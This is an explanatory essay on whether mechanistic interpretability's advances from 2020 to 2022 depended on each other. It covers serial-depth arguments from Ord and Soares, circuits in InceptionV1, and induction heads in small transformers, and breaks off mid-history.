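# Did each step in mechanistic interpretability need the one before? The record from 2020 to 2025

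## Why the order of discoveries matters, and how to test it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's internal numbers to try to work out what the network computes. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, and nobody writes down the resulting program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Many researchers are trying to close this gap in the hope of detecting and controlling dangerous behaviour that tests of a model's outputs would miss.

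Between March 2020 and March 2025, one line of mechanistic interpretability research went through five steps: circuits in vision models (2020 to 2021); circuits in transformers, the networks behind modern language models (2021 to 2022); a theory of how networks pack many concepts into few neurons (2022); sparse autoencoders, which try to separate those concepts (2021 to 2024); and attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at a particular answer (2024 to 2025). In that order, each step seems to depend on the one before, and whether it did matters in practice. If safety research needs a long sequence of dependent steps, adding money and people later cannot make up for a late start. If the steps depended less on each other, a large effort shortly before very capable AI arrives could do much of the same work, with better models to study.

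### Serial depth and nearsightedness

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the term "serial depth" for the need to do some work in a long sequence of stages, each finished before the next begins. His example is a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey in place before they can start on the next, however large the crew. Deep and novel research might also require such a sequence. If so, it would be better to start sooner, because people who join late have to work in parallel, and each extra person adds less.

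Ord weighed this against nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to know what form it will take, so early work is more likely to be misdirected. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the largest risk, that she chose the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She might also have finished faster with tools that other people built later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

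Serial depth was the consideration Ord felt least sure of. He wrote that people obviously should not save research labour until the last possible year, but he could not say how many years ahead they needed to begin. The examples he knew from the business literature ran to a couple of years at most. If that were also typical of research, a field could wait until quite late and lose little. He advised using the early years to choose a direction, train people and build a movement, and doing specialist research early mainly where it served those ends.

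Ord later added another reason to begin early, which he credited to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when the danger will come. If it comes soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra unit of work will have counted for more. Early research is a hedge against this possibility. The argument holds even if no piece of research depends on any other, so a good case for starting early is not by itself evidence of serial depth.

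In 2014 Ord assumed, based on a survey of 174 experts, that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years off. In March 2026 Ord's *Broad Timelines* gave a median date of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. A median twelve years away weakens the argument from nearsightedness, since researchers can already study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. It also leaves less time for any chain of research that takes a decade.

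A newer argument for waiting is that AI may supply the labour. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and a co-author (2026) make this argument about AI strategy in *Which questions can't we punt*, but their reasoning also applies to interpretability. They expect AI to multiply the capacity for strategy research a hundredfold at some point, perhaps in about five years, and advise postponing whatever can wait until then. They make an exception for at least one foundational question, which might need "new theoretical underpinnings and a lot of serial time". So even people who favour waiting need to know which research involves many steps that each depend on the one before.

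### A toy model of serial time

In 2022, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical example. In it, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to assume 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also gives 900 person-years of correct work. The remaining 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 calendar years each. These can also be done in parallel, but adding people doesn't shorten any of them.

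If AGI is 26 years away, 40 people are enough to finish the work with a year to spare. Four take the long pieces and finish in year 25, while the other 36 complete five short pieces each, for a total of 180.

Now bring AGI forward by two years, to year 24. Each person on the short pieces has time for only four of them, so that part of the project needs 45 people where 36 would have done. Nine extra recruits repair the damage. The long pieces all stand one year short of completion, and a thousand extra recruits would not finish them. Nor would a gift of the entire 900 person-years at the outset, because the shortage is in calendar time. With W person-years of divisible work, N people, and a longest indivisible stretch of L years, the project takes at least

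max(L, W/N) years.

Hiring more researchers reduces W/N but doesn't change L. Soares applied the model to researchers who speed up AI progress a little in exchange for a lot of safety work. In this example, he called losing two years "a death sentence", even with all the parallel research gained in return.

One reader restated the model as a sequence of three stages, which is closer to the case of interpretability. Each stage needs at least five years no matter how many people join, so all three take at least fifteen. Under this model, a project that cuts the current stage from eight years to seven does more harm than good if it also moves AGI from sixteen years away to fourteen, because that leaves too little time to finish all three stages.

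The argument depends on how long the indivisible pieces are, and Soares chose 25 years for illustration. If he had chosen five, a few extra hires would have made up for losing two years out of 26. He expected long pieces because of the history of mathematics and physics. He thought general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed one researcher to rework the basic concepts for years, and that fields often have to train a new generation on a half-right theory before anyone sees past it. These are serious examples, but they come from theory, and he gave no measured example from research on actual AI systems.

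He thought that research close to the observation of existing systems is more parallel, since many people can observe at once, and that research that needs the right concepts is more serial. His clearest example of parallel work was many people studying an artificial mind, given enough success with transparency tools, which is close to a description of mechanistic interpretability. He doubted that this would work out in practice, and has argued elsewhere that alignment researchers' efforts do not "stack". A commenter replied that parts of interpretability have to happen in series, and gave as examples the search for the best way to interpret transformers and a recent finding about networks designed to have more readable neurons.

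The two positions are compatible. In Soares's example, the transparency tools already exist, while the commenter was asking how such tools get invented. Another participant in the discussion proposed that inventing a framework is the slow part, and that after that, a field can have an enormous number of talented engineers work in parallel. Mechanistic interpretability can be used to check this, because its researchers invented tools between 2020 and 2025 and left a public, dated record.

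### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, or vectors. An image or a piece of text enters as numbers, and the network passes them through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector into another. The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function g, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. For an incoming vector x and weights w, leaving out a constant that many networks add,

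activation = g(w · x).

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Training adjusts the network's weights, which number in the billions in a large language model, until the network does well on its training examples. The weights stay fixed after training, but activations still change from input to input.

Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of these numbers, but printing them doesn't show what they represent. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "curve at this angle" or "text about Texas". In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a second survey, defines features more broadly, as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are a point in a space of 1,000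 dimensions, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space can run along one axis or be a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 of neuron 12 and 0.6 of neuron 40.

The distinction matters because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a group of edge detectors, a curve detector and the weights connecting them can form a circuit.

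There is a mathematical reason to expect single neurons to mean something, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. Take a network with two layers and no function g, so that its output is xW₁W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Rotate the vector in the middle by any rotation O, then undo the rotation:

xW₁ O O⁻¹ W₂ = xW₁W₂.

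The output is the same, so the axes of the middle layer are arbitrary. Once g acts on each number separately, this no longer works, because rotating before g gives a different result from rotating after it. That makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but it does not guarantee one feature per neuron, and researchers still disagree about how close real networks come to that.

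### The transformer in outline

Today's leading language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector. Ferrando and colleagues describe the rest of the calculation in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to.

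A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network) works on each position separately. If x is the stream at one position as it enters the layer, then, leaving out a step that rescales the numbers,

after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x and the earlier positions)

after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Attention consists of several heads working at the same time. Each head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. For example, a model continuing "A report about the Impressionists" must choose between "has" and "have". The nearest noun is plural, but a head can fetch from "report" the information that the subject is singular.

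The MLP contains the neurons. Each has a vector of incoming weights, which works as a pattern detector on the stream, and an outgoing vector. With n for a neuron's activation,

MLP(x′) = n₁ · out₁ + n₂ · out₂ + … , where each n = g(x′ · in).

A neuron with activation 0 adds nothing, and one with activation 3 adds three times its outgoing vector. But no function like g acts separately on each number in the residual stream, so by the rotation argument there is no general reason to expect any single one of those numbers to mean anything.

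After the last layer, a table of weights converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, with a term for each head, each MLP and the original token. An investigator can therefore calculate how much a given head contributed directly to the score for "has". Indirect effects, in which one component changes the input to a later one, are much harder to separate.

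### Four questions for each step

One research result can follow another for several reasons, and only some of these limit how fast a field can move. In any step between 2020 and 2025, the earlier result may have been a technical prerequisite for the later one, a motivating result or neither. A technical prerequisite is something the later method uses and could not work without. For example, if a method draws diagrams using features that another method extracts, the extraction has to come first. A motivating result gives people a reason to try a method they already had. It can matter a great deal, because a young field has more possible methods than people to try them. But someone could have thought to try the method sooner, or a funder could have paid for the attempt without waiting for the motivating result, so in that sense the delay was avoidable.

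A second question is whether the method was available earlier. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding, citing a 1996 reference. They also see a resemblance between recent circuit research and projects from the early 1990s that extracted simple step-by-step machines from recurrent neural networks. If a method went unused for that long, something other than the method was missing. But the dates can mislead, because a technique may exist in neuroscience or statistics for decades before there is a network worth applying it to.

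If a second group reached the same result without the supposed predecessor, the field did not strictly need that predecessor. It therefore also helps to look for independent discoveries, which the history of science gives good reason to do. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, notes that Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 cases in 1922, and he gives calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) among his own examples.

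Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test the pattern on a large scale, using a citation measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but not its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. Then

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

A high D means that later authors cite the paper in place of the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 much-cited papers with a D above 0.2 and grouped those that had displaced the same predecessor as multiple solutions to one problem. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which Watson and Crick published in 1953 and which Li and colleagues say Franklin and Gosling proposed independently. The example is awkward because Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray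 data. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects every version of the index that tries to deduce breakthroughs from citation patterns. The older, hand-made lists are enough to justify looking for a second route to a discovery, but they don't show how often one exists.

The last question is which outside input the step depended on, such as a capable enough model, more computing power, or a technique from another field. The commenter who answered Soares gave the example of filters (pattern detectors), which make no sense to a human reader in a shallow network trained on handwritten digits but mostly do in a deep network trained on a large collection of photographs. If so, early interpretability research had to wait for deep networks, and more interpretability researchers would not have shortened the wait. Such delays look serial on a timeline, but a late push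 would not have to repeat them, because the models would already exist.

### What one history cannot settle

The writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, concedes that without a time machine nobody can prove that technology had to develop in a certain order. His best substitute is evidence from ancient history, when continents with little or no contact invented things in a similar order. Interpretability has no comparably isolated groups, because its researchers read each other's papers. When two groups publish the same idea at about the same time, both may have taken it from a third.

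One clear case of researchers reaching a later result without an earlier step shows that the step was not strictly necessary, but failing to find such a case shows very little. The historian John Hedley Brooke reports that the sociologist Robert Merton thought single discoveries were ones that others would have made if someone had not made them first. On this view, scientists care about priority, and someone else would have made Darwin's discovery if he had not. Rivals who drop a project when they lose the race leave no paper behind. A participant in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 online discussion started by the researcher John Wentworth, argued that it is hard to confirm a discovery was one of a kind unless the world then neglected it for a long time, as it did Mendel's laws of heredity. That test can't be applied to a result that everyone in a field reads in its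 first week.

A citation is poor evidence that one discovery depended on another. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes how the disruption index fails when two groups make the same discovery simultaneously and one paper cites the other. The index treats the cited paper as a source of the discovery in the other. Readers can make the same mistake, because researchers sometimes cite earlier work out of courtesy or because they found it when their own was nearly done, and reference lists don't record why a paper was cited.

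Dates are similarly weak evidence, because a year between two papers may have gone into research that nobody could have hurried, into hiring, or into another project. The starting point matters too. Barez and colleagues count work from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the field's history, although it is older than the field's name, and a chain that begins in 2020 leaves out whatever its first researchers had learned from that earlier work. The five steps were also chosen in hindsight. Someone looking back from the attribution graphs of 2025 will pick out the papers that led there and tend to pass over those that led elsewhere.

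## 2020 to 2021: circuits in vision models

The first of the five steps began with a single image classifier, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that they could read small, meaningful algorithms from its weights. They all worked at OpenAI, where Chris Olah led the Clarity team. Their essay came out in March 2020 and opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill.

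InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a small group to go through one by one. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's pattern detector at every position in the image and produces a separate activation for each position. A neuron's weights form small grids, which give the importance of each incoming feature above, below and to either side of that position.

### How to look at one neuron

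The group's main tool was feature visualization, which means generating an image that excites a chosen neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article that Olah co-wrote, credits the core idea to a paper from 2009. The method starts with an image of random noise. It calculates how the neuron's activation a would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises a, and repeats:

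new image = old image + step size × ∂a/∂(image).

In this simple form, the method fails because it produces a noisy pattern that excites the neuron strongly but that people can't recognize as anything. Much of the research between 2009 and 2017 went into preventing this. One remedy penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Some researchers kept the image realistic by using a second network trained on real photographs, but this made it hard to tell which parts of the image came from the network they were studying.

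Researchers also looked at dataset examples, the real photographs that activate a neuron at various strengths, which can correct a misleading visualization. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the generated image showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The real photographs also showed this texture, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

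### What Olah expected in 2019

Four months before *Zoom In*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* under the name evhub (2019). Olah called the account pretty accurate. He believed that people could translate a whole network into understandable code if they put in enough effort and inspected every neuron. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

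He ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Developers would inspect a model before releasing it, and if it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. He also hoped that researchers would design networks by understanding them instead of by trial and error, as most did, and that they could give a model feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers. His most ambitious idea was to train a model only to predict data and then study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world, so that nobody would need to let it act.

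Olah also expected the difficulty of interpreting models to change as they improved. Very simple models are easy to understand. He thought somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and express muddled ones instead. Better models should have clearer concepts until they reach about human level, after which their concepts would become increasingly alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. If he was right, better networks would remove part of the difficulty without any interpretability research.

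He expected quick results because many easy problems were still unsolved, the work needed little computing power, and neuroscientists and systems biologists could move into it with skills they already had. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed Hubinger's post, did not expect the manual inspection of neurons and weights to scale. He also pointed out that a network may use simple concepts that are still hard to recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists find with human brains.

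### Three claims, and a car detector

*Zoom In* turned this outlook into three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often single neurons, and people can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality.

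They presented all three claims as speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was mainly that they had seen two kinds of low-level feature in several classifiers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later gave universality some support by finding line detectors that combine into curve detectors in a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from InceptionV1's.

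The second claim set the work apart. Researchers often looked at the weights in a network's first layer, where the inputs are pixels, but rarely at later ones. Olah compared a deeper layer to a program whose variables have lost their names in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 conference talk. A weight of 0.7 between two neurons can be part of an explanation only once the reader knows what each neuron detects, such as wheels for one and cars for the other.

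A neuron midway through InceptionV1 that detects cars shows how this works. The researchers first found the neurons in the previous layer with strong connections to it, and used visualizations and photographs to work out that these detect windows, car bodies and wheels. They then looked at the grid of weights from each. If w(f, p) is the weight on feature f at position p, and a(f, p) is that feature's activation there, the car neuron's input is

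input = sum over all f and p of w(f, p) × a(f, p),

and its activation is the input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The window weights are positive near the top of the grid, and the wheel weights are positive near the bottom.

A grid with two rows and invented weights shows the effect. Windows have a weight of +2 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, wheels have −1 in the top row and +2 in the bottom row, and car body has +1 in either. An upright car, with windows above and body and wheels below, gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The same car upside down gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, so the neuron stays at zero. The parts are the same in both cases, but the weights encode a rule about their arrangement, roughly "windows over wheels", which could not be learned from a list of things that excite the neuron.

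Experimenters can test the predictions of such a reading by changing the weights. Another InceptionV1 circuit handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to both. Olah reported that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

### Ten curve detectors

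The team tested its methods most thoroughly on a family of ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curves at different angles. They chose curves because sceptics already accepted that networks detect edges, and detecting curves is only a modest step beyond that. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on one of these, neuron 379. Feature visualization of this neuron always produced curves, even when the researchers tried to make the images varied. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so photographs alone might have suggested that it detected clocks.

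Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way or images with no curve. Strong activations matched the curve labels well. But strong activations are rare, so "Curve Detectors" also weighted activations by size and frequency to estimate how much of the neuron's total output came from each kind of image. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and shows that many images labelled as having no curve contained faint ones. That explanation may well be right, but it leaves the claim that the neuron has no important second function less secure than the claim that curves excite it.

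They also used methods from visual neuroscience. As they rotated a photograph, one curve detector gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started. Curves they drew themselves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average, and sharp angles produced weaker ones. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

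The weights showed how the network builds these detectors. A neuron in the curve layer has positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors, and these weights are arranged along a curve. At each point on that curve, an early detector with a similar orientation excites the neuron, and one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. In still earlier layers, edge detectors combine to form rough line detectors, which combine to form line detectors and the early curve detectors.

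To check this account, the team wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of an empty network, using only what they had learned about the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these artificial neurons with InceptionV1's trained ones on drawn curves and found that their responses were approximately the same across a range of sizes and angles. This is good evidence that the explanation was sufficient, since a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector. But matching responses to drawn curves is a weaker test than the one Gabriel Goh had proposed in a 2019 comment on Hubinger's post, which was that an interpretable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its accuracy.

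The family of curve detectors turned out to be incomplete. *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the range of angles, partly filled by neurons that respond to two different angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used a later method, sparse autoencoders, to find additional detectors in those gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats all of these detectors as fragments of one continuous representation of a curve's angle. The hand-built network can accurately describe how the neurons work even if single neurons are an awkward way to divide up what they represent.

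### Cats, cars and dogs

Other neurons were hard to explain this way. The best-known example, neuron 55 in a later layer, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers concluded that these had no subtle property in common, such as a shared shape, because some of the generated images contained whiskers and furry legs while others contained shiny car fronts.

Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for interpreting weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them matter. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such neurons into pure features or to train networks without them.

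In "Zoom In", the car detector gave a clue to why some neurons respond to unrelated things. It responds to cars and apparently nothing else, so the network had already separated cars from other things. But the next layer had no equally pure car neuron. Instead, the car detector's output went to several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. "Zoom In" called this superposition and suggested that the network was saving neurons. A photograph rarely shows both a car and a dog, so later layers can usually distinguish which of the two activated the shared neurons. The paper also gave a geometric argument. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

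The circuit shows that the network mixed cars and dogs after it had a clean car detector, which counts against the idea that it couldn't tell them apart. It does not show that the network mixed them to save space. The theory of 2022 would develop that hypothesis, and in 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

### What had to come first

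Much of this had precedents. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had described a neuron that responds to the faces of humans, cats and lions. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair had used neuroscience methods to study how units in an image classifier respond to shapes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) says that the early circuits work would have looked familiar to Hubel and Wiesel, who studied single cells in the visual cortex decades earlier.

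The closest precedent came in 2017. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled neurons automatically. They used a large set of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, and added automatically generated colour names for every pixel. For each neuron they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and measured how far these overlapped with the regions labelled with each concept:

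score = area in both / area in either.

Network Dissection counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04. The paper applied this method to several networks, including GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, which an earlier study had found to be just as interpretable. They rotated the activations of one AlexNet layer at random, which preserves all the information in it, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. This result gave quantitative support for studying single neurons, three years before *Zoom In*.

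Automatic labels could not have replaced the manual work, though. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted the automatic description for 71% of the neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the image set had few labels for low-level patterns. The Circuits thread concentrated on early layers, where the automatic labels were worst. More importantly, *Network Dissection* labelled neurons but did not explain how the network computed them. The new step was reading the weights between neurons in deeper layers, which Olah began trying in 2018.

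The technical prerequisites were therefore a trained network with readable neurons and a way to find out what those neurons detect. Most of the necessary pieces were in place by 2015, and both prerequisites existed by 2017. Researchers began using these tools to study weights soon after.

Labour took longer, but it was easy to divide because different people could study different neurons. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had spent thousands of hours studying neurons, and by mid-2020 they understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well. Even 10,000 hours is only five or six years of full-time work for one person. In Soares's model, this is almost all W, the work that more people can finish sooner. Olah counted only about ten researchers on circuits projects, in an online group with more than 300 members.

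Some of this work was optional. The team planned to spend a week on the curve family and spent months, though by their own account they understood the basics at first glance. The extra months produced a much stronger case for sceptics and some reusable techniques, but a later researcher who wanted only to read weights could have started from that first understanding. Such a researcher also didn't need the catalogue of neurons or the claim of universality, which the team thought their programme could survive without.

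Finding an approach that worked may have been the slowest part. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Olah recalled spending about three years on dead ends, including attempts to visualize very small networks. DeepDream, a technique that exaggerates whatever a layer detects in an image, appeared in 2015, and he needed roughly two more years to understand how to use it as a scientific tool. More researchers might have ruled out the dead ends in parallel, but it is less clear that they would have shortened the two years of thinking. This is one person's memory of his own work, but it fits the suggestion that frameworks take longer to invent than to apply.

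The work on vision models produced a method that others could adapt to language models. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes Anthropic's later work on language models as using similar strategies of breaking a network into parts and locating their functions. The vision work also gave a small group of people practice in reading weights, and it left unsolved the problem that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this problem first among the reasons researchers moved away from studying neurons, and the earliest paper it cites for the problem is *Zoom In*.

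But the problem was public before the circuits work began. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* had shown the same neuron 55 responding to cats, foxes and cars, and had suggested that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. Researchers could have started looking for better units then. The circuits work added a practical reason to look, because mixed neurons made it hard to read the weights. It also offered a first guess at why those neurons formed.

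## 2021 to 2022: circuits in transformers

In 2021 a group at Anthropic, a new AI company, moved this research from images to text. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and Chris Olah chose language when they started the company, and that they had to develop new mathematics and software for it. The group's first long account, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), came out that December. It studied transformers with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, a large commercial language model of the time. These small transformers also had no MLPs, only attention heads.

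### Where to look and what to copy

Without MLPs, the final residual stream is the token's vector plus the outputs of all the heads. Heads also read the stream through a table of weights, with no function like g in between. If an earlier head writes through a table W_out and a later one reads through W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of the connection between them, even if they are many layers apart. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights. Like the weights between neurons in InceptionV1, they are hard to interpret without knowing what they connect.

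The group then split each head into two parts. Let xᵢ be the stream at the current position i, and xⱼ the stream at an earlier position j (or at i itself). The head computes a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xⱼ, and multiplies them to get a score for the pair. Leaving out a scaling constant,

scoreᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ.

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

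Aᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreᵢₖ).

With these weights, the head's output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ.

W_Q and W_K matter only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. W_O and W_V matter only through their product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those tokens. Researchers can study the copying alone by holding the attention weights fixed, which makes the whole attention-only model a linear function of its input tokens.

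### Models with zero, one and two layers

A model with no layers converts the current token directly into scores for the next one. If W_E is the table that gives each token its vector, and W_U the table that converts the stream into scores, then for a token t

scores = W_U W_E t.

The best such a model can do is learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

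A single attention layer adds a term for each head h:

scoresᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) tⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues got this equation by multiplying out the layers, so that each term follows one path from an input token to the output. The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how attending to one token affects the score of another. The QK circuit expands in the same way into a table of which tokens attend to which. Every weight in these tables connects two words or pieces of words, so researchers don't first have to work out what the two ends represent, as they did with neurons in vision models.

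Together, the two tables describe rules that link an earlier token, the current token and the next one. One rule raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in", and another raises the score of "bay" after "keep … at". But the QK table relates "keep" only to the current token, "in" or "at", and the OV table relates it only to the next token, "mind" or "bay". A single head that implements both rules must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The group often found errors of this kind in the weights. Most heads were simpler. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to.

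With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. They had no hidden algorithm left to find, but the tables had far more entries than a person could keep in mind.

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. That output can change a later head's query, its key, or the information it copies. In the two-layer model the group studied most closely, the changes to keys mattered most. They made possible the induction head, a kind of head that Olah had discovered and the group named.

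### An induction head at work

If the text so far is A B C A, with each letter standing for a token, an induction head predicts B because B followed A last time. It depends on another head in the layer below, which attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The table shows the result, with invented match scores.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes | Score against the query "A" |
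|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | 0 |
| 2 | B | "the token before this was A" | 5 |
| 3 | C | "the token before this was B" | 0 |
| 4 | A | "the token before this was C" | 0 |

At position 4, the induction head's query represents the current token, A. The induction head's keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches position 2 rather than the earlier A. Softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. The OV circuit then copies B from position 2, which raises B's score.

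A one-layer model of the standard kind can't do this, because its key at position 2 can depend on the token B and on the position, but not on the token before B.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fitted the account, since the induction heads' QK circuits favoured matching tokens and their OV circuits favoured copying. The group later found a software bug that had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit was somewhat more complicated than the minimal one in the table.

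### From toy models to large ones

An algorithm in a two-layer model could have been a curiosity. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used this term for a model's tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Their measure was

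in-context learning = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500,

where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

The group followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the measure jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early on, when induction heads also formed. Neither happened in the standard one-layer models.

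Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the architecture of some small models so that each key became a blend of the keys at two neighbouring positions, with the proportion s set by training:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁.

This gives a head direct access to information it would otherwise need from a previous-token head. One-layer models now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

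"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports experiments that removed heads from trained models one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. This is strong causal evidence, because only heads can bring in information from earlier tokens in such models. Removing induction heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning. But removing a head can also disturb the MLPs after it, so the size of the drop is a less reliable measure of the head's contribution.

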